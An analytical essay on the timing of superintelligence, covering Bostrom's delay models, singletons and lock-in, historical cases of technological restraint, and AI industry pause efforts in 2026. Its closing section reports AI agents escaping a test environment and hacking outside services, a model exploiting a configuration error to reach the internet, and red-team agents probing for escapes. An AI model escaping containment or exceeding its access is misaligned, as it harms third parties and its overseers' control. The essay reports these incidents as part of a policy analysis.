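Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from a premise that seems to favour haste. An advanced civilisation could support enormous populations with the energy of the stars, which goes to waste until then. He supposes that about ten billion people could live around each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. More than ten trillion possible lives would then be lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 possible lives per second.

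Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about safety than about how fast technology advances. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting one year late would lose a billionth of the total value, whereas one extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

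This comparison leaves out the danger of waiting. Suppose war, engineered diseases and other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Ten years of delay would then cancel out a one-percentage-point gain in safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against the risk of waiting and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

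The ten-million-year figure also depends on humanity having a very long future. *The Time of Perils* (2025) starts from Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century and examines the case where the risk never falls. The chance of disaster within a thousand years would then be 84%, and humanity would last only about 550 more years on average. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of about five years. The case for very long delays therefore depends on the present danger being temporary. If only superintelligence could end that danger, this would be a reason not to wait too long.

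Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), give another reason to go slowly. They propose a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future is worth creating. Past societies were confident in moral views that now seem terrible, and present ones may be making similar mistakes. Settling the galaxy or redesigning the human mind could make such a mistake permanent.

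This proposal does not necessarily favour slower AI research. Safety comes first in Ord's plan, and if safety requires superintelligence, the reflection would begin after the intelligence explosion. A singleton that followed the plan might develop AI fairly quickly, then wait centuries before settling space or altering human minds. It would also have to prevent anyone from acting early while leaving people free enough to revise their views, and these aims could easily conflict.

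### The case for speed from people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom already made an exception for utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view, who care about people who exist or will exist anyway but see no loss in people never being born. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates this balance. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy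 as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

The more useful version of the model allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m be the annual death rate before the launch and n the rate after a successful one. Let f be the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to

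(m − n) ÷ (m + f)

and launching immediately if the risk is already lower. With his assumptions, m is 1/40 and n is 1/1,400. The table applies the rule to a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
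| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the third row, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%. About 2.5% of people die during that year who would have had an even chance of a very long life, a loss equivalent to about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year would gain slightly less than two points and lose about the same, so it is time to launch.

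The longest delays are in the middle of the table because very fast research soon makes the system safe enough, and when research is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little in return.

These results depend heavily on several assumptions. For example, if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 33%, and the delay in the third row would rise from 9.4 years to about 19.5.

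The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best delay depends most on the model's assumptions when safety progress is slow. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model recommends no delay. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before raises the delay to 29 years, and making life after the launch twice as good brings it back to zero. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, the best delay is 4.4 years. If the risk instead halves each year, all four versions recommend waiting between three and four years.

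The death rate also seems too high for short delays. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With the lower rate, the rule gives a delay of about 20 years in the third row instead of 9.4, or somewhat less if we account for the ageing of people now alive. This strengthens the case for waiting even for someone who ignores future generations, though it supports decades of delay at most.

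Bostrom also considers what happens if the rate of progress in safety research changes over time. He distinguishes the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers can study the real system only once it exists, so he expects the first weeks or months of the pause to be unusually productive, followed by diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years.

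If the decision-maker can also change the date when AGI arrives, the best choice in the model is often to bring it forward, so that the productive period starts sooner. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that nobody can set the date at will, but a singleton that could control research would come close. It might therefore hurry at first and slow down later.

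If tests could reveal how dangerous the system was, the best launch date would depend on their results. In another version of the model, the initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing a given test. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and wait after failures. A singleton could follow this policy without worrying about a rival's launch date, although its leaders might still ignore bad results.

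The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to use its narrow calculation as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view by itself, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethical view.

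That reply is fair, and the paper explicitly avoids recommending a policy. But what it omits could easily reverse the answer, because most people care about their grandchildren, their culture and the survival of humanity as well as their own remaining years. An average can also hide an appalling outcome. In the 97% calculation, a small chance that everybody survives counts the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years.

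### Which singletons would wait?

A democratic world body would probably give most weight to people now alive, since they are the voters, but they would disagree about how long to wait. In the earlier case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, by Bostrom's rule a person with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left almost 13 years. Young people would probably want to wait even longer, because they are unlikely to die soon.

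People in poverty or pain also have less to lose from an early launch, so a government that prioritized the worst off would move faster. Comfortable voters would have reason to oppose the faster pace.

Such a body might also keep postponing the launch without ever deciding against it. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation may prefer to wait another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it if there is a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over timing.

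A 75-year-old ruler who wants to live to see the results, and has about ten years left, would gain almost nothing from safety work that took two decades. More generally, Binder's model implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

But a ruler already enjoys unusual power and comfort, and superintelligence could threaten both. A 45-year-old dictator might wait a long time. An elderly one might too if ordinary medicine could stop him ageing, so he would have an incentive to speed up medical research while restraining AI. Advancing medicine before AI could also help everyone else. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now.

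A machine with no rivals to fear could be extremely patient, even if growing fast would serve its goals. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* weighs delay against risk for utilitarians, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent that wants as much of something as possible and cares equally about all future times. If the machine could expect to last a billion years, it would be worth delaying up to a thousand years to avoid a one-in-a-million chance that redesigning itself would corrupt its goals.

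That patience might not help people. The machine could modify itself very slowly while building mines, factories and power stations as quickly as possible, because those would pose little risk to its goals. If it could achieve its goals soon, or valued the near future more than the distant one, it would also have less reason to be careful about modifying itself.

### The costs of a single controller

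Even a singleton with good motives could choose the wrong speed. If it overestimated the danger and delayed a safe superintelligence by 50 years, about three billion people would die in the meantime at today's rate, many of them from diseases the superintelligence might have cured. Underestimating the danger could kill everyone. If the singleton waited too long, no other country would be trying a different policy that might expose the mistake.

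Bostrom's main worry about singletons is the more general one that a bad singleton would have no other states to limit the damage it does. He notes that when a state becomes cruel or incompetent, rivals may overtake or invade it, and some of its people can leave. Foreign discoveries eventually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers a model to follow.

Suppose each government has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. If ten governments face that risk independently, at least one will almost certainly stay free. With only one government, there is a 20% chance that nobody stays free. The average share of people under tyranny is the same in both cases, but with one government there may be nowhere to escape to and nobody to help. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their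 feet".

A singleton might also stagnate. A leading company's pause to make its system safer stops being effective once a competitor catches up, but a singleton has no competitors to limit its pause. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent, and that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. Ending a long pause could also be dangerous, because if chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively as soon as the restrictions were lifted.

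The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than earlier dictatorships. In his summary on Econlib (2005), a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because a new leader may not believe in the system. A regime could try to shield future leaders from foreign ideas by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals. Caplan also fears any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and a ruler who stopped ageing would not need a successor.

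Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had put the chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand at 5%, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork. *Stable totalitarianism* regards the danger as less pressing than some others because it requires several unlikely steps, including gaining control of much of the world and then entrenching it. This is less reassuring about a singleton, which would already have control. But a world government would not have to become totalitarian. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who shares Caplan's concern, guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50%.

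Advanced AI could make a regime last far longer than Caplan's thousand years. The physicist Jess Riedel proposed in 2021 that an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change, a definition cited in *What is lock-in?*. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, develops the idea and argues that AGI could let an institution pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

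Such an institution could keep its values from drifting by storing a record of them in many places and using error correction to keep the copies identical. It could check each new system against the record and replace any whose values had changed. If it also held most of the world's economic and military power, a rebellion would be unlikely to succeed, so the main remaining threats would be natural disasters and other civilisations.

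Their argument is about what would be possible, and gives much less reason to think anybody would choose it. The evidence was even thinner before their paper. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on lock-in when arguing that this could be the most important century in history, called his own account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*.

Slowing down could make lock-in less likely for a while, because a singleton without AGI would remain vulnerable to elections, coups and changes of opinion. The risk of lock-in would be greatest when the singleton allowed AGI and decided whom the system should obey. Even a century of caution could therefore end in a bad lock-in if a bad government were in power then.

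A utilitarian cannot ignore this danger for the sake of avoiding extinction, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Suppose a singleton would reduce the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. If it also had a 5% chance of locking in a terrible regime, the chance of avoiding both disasters would still rise from 80% to 85.5%. But if the chance of lock-in exceeded about 11%, creating the singleton would lower the chance of avoiding both. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a few percentage points, so it is uncertain whether a singleton would help or hurt.

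### Diversity under a singleton

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders, so that people could move between them and each society could learn from the others' successes. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might use evolutionary methods to increase diversity where this served its aims.

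Letting regions set their own policies would restore much of what is lost when independent states disappear. Regions could try different schools, laws and economic systems, and a failing region could copy a more successful one. They could also adopt some new technologies at different speeds. If one region allowed genetic enhancement 20 years before the rest, the others could see how it turned out before deciding.

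An intelligence explosion is much less suitable for this kind of experiment, since a region that started one could transform or destroy all the others. The singleton would have to impose a common limit on intelligence explosions, even if it let regions differ in other ways. Diversity would also do little to correct the singleton, because the regions would be independent only as long as it allowed them to be. A bad singleton would have strong reason to close any region that showed people a better alternative.

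## What does the history of restrained technologies show?

No singleton has ever existed, so the closest evidence of what one could do comes from weaker authorities that tried to hold a technology back. People who doubt that anyone can stop a useful technology usually cite the nuclear arms race, while people who disagree have compiled long lists of counterexamples.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), human cloning and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces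 opposing them are weaker than most people think. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that this record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, though he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

These lists mix very different situations. The closest to a singleton is the shogun, who could give orders to every gunsmith in Japan. The states that banned biological weapons had nobody above them to enforce the ban, and American reactor construction nearly stopped without anyone ordering it to.

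### One ruler: guns in Japan and ships in China

Japanese smiths were copying Portuguese matchlock guns by 1545, and gunners made up about 30% of the Japanese army that invaded Korea in 1592. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Maas's list includes the episode as a 250-year firearms ban.

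Japanese historians reject this story, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns, but another article of the order mentioned only swords, and his officials made little effort to collect guns. The order's main purpose was to separate warriors from farmers by what they carried. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, villagers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. One group of mountain villages had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836.

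The shogunate had more success in limiting manufacture. From 1607 it forbade the gunsmiths of Nagahama, one of the main centres, to share their methods or to sell guns without telling the authorities. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, to give them less reason to seek other customers. Workshops in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, but 500 or fewer a year around 1700. Historians disagree about the cause. Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, argues that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation. But the country was at peace, so demand would have fallen anyway.

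It also controlled how people used their guns. In 1610 it threatened to wipe out any village that used them in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal agreement under which lords and rebellious villagers almost never shot at each other. Villagers brought guns to protests to fire signals.

Violations were hard to detect. The lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking at Kunitomo, a town near Nagahama, then set up a secret gun works that operated until the nineteenth century, according to Japan's ministry of land, transport and tourism (MLIT). The shogunate survived this because a hidden workshop making old-fashioned guns could not overthrow it, but a singleton might not survive a secret AI project.

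In July 1853 an American naval squadron under Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with far better guns than Japan had. Within 15 years Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles, and the shogunate had fallen. Its policy had slowed the development of firearms in Japan but not in Europe or America.

After the Second World War, the Allied occupation ordered the Japanese government to collect weapons from civilians. By the end of March 1946, officials had taken about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 swords. Troops searched homes in some areas, and the police spread rumours that the occupiers had special detectors. Some people still buried their weapons. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to this programme rather than to the shoguns. The occupation had no rival, enough staff to search houses and a population that feared it, and it disarmed the country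 far more thoroughly than any shogun had tried to.

China's Ming dynasty gave up long-distance voyages that it fully controlled. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. A new emperor suspended the voyages in 1424, and his successor allowed one more, which was the last. Enforcement was easy because the court paid for the ships and crews, and nobody could hide a fleet of that size. The court also had little reason to continue. The voyages brought tribute and prestige but probably cost more than they earned, and the dynasty needed money to defend its northern frontier against the Mongols.

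China ended only its state expeditions, and private merchants kept sailing, so historians now doubt the popular account that the country gave up seafaring. The merchants sailed despite a ban on private overseas trade that the Ming dynasty had imposed in 1371, decades before Zheng He's first voyage. By the 1540s smuggling had turned into large-scale piracy, and in 1567 the court gave in and licensed private trade from a port in Fujian. Even the story that an official burned the records of the voyages comes from later accounts, some of which say he hid them instead.

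The scientist Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that China's unity made the decision so important because one court could end the voyages for the whole country, whereas Columbus could ask Spain after Portugal turned him down. The argument fits the expensive state fleets well but private shipping badly, since thousands of merchants had their own reasons to sail and the court could not stop them.

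Both governments therefore controlled large, expensive projects much better than small, profitable ones. Neither faced a foreign rival that would punish it for holding back until foreigners arrived with better ships and guns. A singleton would still have smugglers, but it would keep the advantage of having no foreign rivals, at least on Earth.

### Many states with nobody above them

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The authority would have been close to a singleton in nuclear matters.

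The two sides could not agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would give them up only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors while its rival still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union wanted all states to ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls, which meant the United States would have had to disarm before it could check that nobody else was building any. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no chance of adoption because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

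The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, and learned of the test when aircraft picked up radioactive debris. The incentive to build the bomb was about as strong as possible, and a violator of a ban could have gone undetected for years.

A more modest agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did better. It took effect in 1970 and let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members agreed not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There were probably six when the treaty took effect, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and there are nine now. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook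 or considered.

The treaty was only part of the reason. Many states had less need for a bomb because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them, and in the 1970s Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their efforts. Making plutonium or enriched uranium also requires large plants, which inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding but can still miss. Iraq, a member of the treaty, hid a large programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

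The regime also did little to restrain the leading nuclear states. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. A similar agreement on AI could keep dozens of countries out of the race without slowing the leaders, who determine when an intelligence explosion starts.

The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same rule to everyone, but it has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. It gave up little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be much use on a battlefield. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the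 authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Almost nothing about such work is visible from outside, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, raises a similar problem with AI. A reactor under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

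Human reproductive cloning has been restrained with very little formal coordination. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned cloning people, but a 2005 UN declaration against it is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, no human clone has been confirmed.

Grace considers the case notable because cloning and genetic manipulation could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued them, even without an explicit agreement. The incentive to clone people was probably weaker than this suggests. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so early human cloning would have meant many failed pregnancies and sick children. A government that cloned its best scientists would also have to wait more than 20 years for results, and the clones might not want to become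 scientists.

A small clinic could break the rule without attracting attention. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The public learned about the experiment after the girls were born, so punishment could only deter later attempts.

### A slowdown that nobody planned

Nuclear power supplies about 20% of American electricity. Yet by March 2023 the country had finished, or was finishing, only two reactors that it had started building after 1978, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and work on them started in 2013.

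No government decided to restrain nuclear power. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and their movement grew, but it never defeated nuclear power in national politics. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts does not know whether activists intended this or whether regulators simply had no reason to care about getting plants built. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected, so they would have dropped some planned plants anyway.

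The country as a whole had a large incentive to build nuclear reactors. AI Impacts estimates that if rules allowed cheaper plants, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year, or about 4% of total electricity sales, and prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year. But the companies that had to pay for the reactors would get few of those benefits. A utility doesn't earn more when fewer people die of air pollution. Regulators also had an incentive to be cautious, since the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for a plant that ran safely.

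The slowdown then reinforced itself. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, and reactor builders were doing so until about 1970. Fewer orders meant less practice and fewer small experiments with new designs, so reactors stayed expensive.

Violations were almost impossible to hide, because nobody can secretly build and run a commercial power station. But the restraint was local. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. The American case also shows that a technology can slow down without anyone gaining control of its pace. Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, but over the next 20 years they led to only two new reactors, both at Vogtle.

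### What the cases have in common

| Case | Incentive to go ahead | Visibility of violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | weak in peacetime | low | slower development until 1853, but no ban |
| Ming state voyages | weak | high | stopped for good |
| Ming private trade | strong | low | smuggling, then legal trade from 1567 |
| Baruch Plan | very strong | low | no agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
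| Spread of nuclear weapons | strong for some states | moderate | three more nuclear powers since 1970 |
| Biological weapons | weak for most states | very low | secret Soviet programme |
| Human cloning | probably weak | low | no confirmed case |
| American nuclear power | strong, but widely spread | very high | near-halt for decades |

In these cases, restraint lasted only where few people had much to gain by breaking it or where others could easily see them doing so. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI requires large, easily tracked facilities. If the number of chips needed keeps falling, AI research will become easier to hide, as smuggling was under the Ming.

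### How much the lists can prove

Eight rows are too few to establish a rule, and neither of the longer lists gives the most helpful figure, the share of serious attempts at restraint that worked. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of actors who gave up something valuable. A search like this can prove that restraint happens, but it can't show how often restraint fails. Maas's 160 cases would be 16% of all tempting technologies if there have been 1,000, and 1.6% if there have been 10,000.

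Maas identifies a bias in the other direction, which is that people remember the weapons states built and mostly forget the ones they rejected. Few people know that Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact a treaty, a budget fight or public pressure stopped it.

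He is probably right that many cases are missing. But some of the listed cases may not belong there, and he says many need further analysis. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but their heavy, short-range batteries explain it at least as well. The Japanese firearms ban looks very different after Enomoto's article. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* had investigated only three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases that had not been investigated.

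### Weapons and sources of wealth

A weapon is valuable largely because other people have weapons. If every state gave up anthrax bombs, each would lose very little, so a ban is attractive to everyone who trusts it. But people who give up a technology that would make them richer forgo that wealth every year, even if everybody else gives it up too. AI could be both a weapon and a source of wealth, so a ban that ended the military competition would still leave a strong reason to cheat.

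American nuclear power is the closest of these cases to a general source of wealth, but utilities could burn coal or gas instead and pay somewhat more. AI that can do almost any job may have no comparable substitute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* also points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, whereas a reactor takes much longer to pay off. According to Maas, states found it easier to give up technologies that needed many uncertain steps before they produced anything useful, while AI developers can sell what they make along the way.

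In 2023, AI Impacts argued that people had already resisted temptations larger than AI. It valued geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, compared with about $100 billion a year in funding for AI. Spending on AI has since grown greatly, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The comparison also sets geoengineering's value to the whole world against what investors were actually spending on AI. AI Impacts says the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value.

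Grace answers the argument from wealth that if a type of AI would probably destroy the people who built it, it would be worth no more to them than a useless machine, and no economic force would push them to build it. This is correct if they believe the AI is that dangerous. But companies and governments disagree about the danger, and each new system may be profitable and fairly safe until one is not. The incentive would then disappear only for the final step, which people may not recognise beforehand.

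### Why a partial authority would not be enough

The Tokugawa and Ming cases are the best historical support for the idea that only a global authority could set the pace of a transition. Each government ruled one of the largest or richest societies of its time, but neither could affect what European shipbuilders and gunmakers did. A country that restrained AI on its own would be in the same position, and if progress abroad were fast, its isolation might last months instead of centuries.

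It doesn't follow that a global authority would succeed. The shoguns tolerated thousands of unregistered guns for two centuries because each one added only slightly to the danger. AI Impacts makes the same point about reactors, arguing that two are roughly twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. Preventing most AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

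Detection would also have to be much faster than it was in the past. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme in about 1973, and a defector revealed how large it was 16 years later. Even if inspectors found a secret AI project in a tenth of that time, about 19 months, they would be too late to interrupt a software explosion that took a year.

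## Can the pace be set without a singleton?

In 2026, AI companies and governments tried to slow AI development without any authority above them all. They made many promises and stopped some work for days or weeks, but outsiders could confirm very little of it.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company could easily pause alone, but that this would mostly change who was ahead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the offer was a genuine call to slow down. The offer committed Anthropic to little, since nobody had a way to verify a pause.

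In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped.

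The American government had already held some models back. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. So a state can delay a release, but the company can still use the unreleased model for its own research, which is the self-reinforcing part of the process.

The longest stops in training followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune. Smaller runs continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026). OpenAI said its new security standards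 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and in some cases reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. In late October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

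In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more general proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluator access. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Four days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

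Later that month, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in publishing a white paper on the intelligence explosion. They warned that a year of progress might happen in weeks, though they thought this far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they called for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. Like the July signatories, they were asking for ways to slow AI development that did not yet exist.

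Governments have agreed to measures that fall short of controlling the pace of AI development. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These milestones concern whether companies keep their models under control and do not limit how fast the models improve. The United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The channel could help after an accident, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.

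Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted federal law to include a speed limit on AI research by AI. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said the delay might be extended if security was not good enough by January.

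On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. A company would need to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing is some indirect evidence that the delay is real, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. But the filing doesn't show how long the delay was, or whether the company would have been ready in November anyway.

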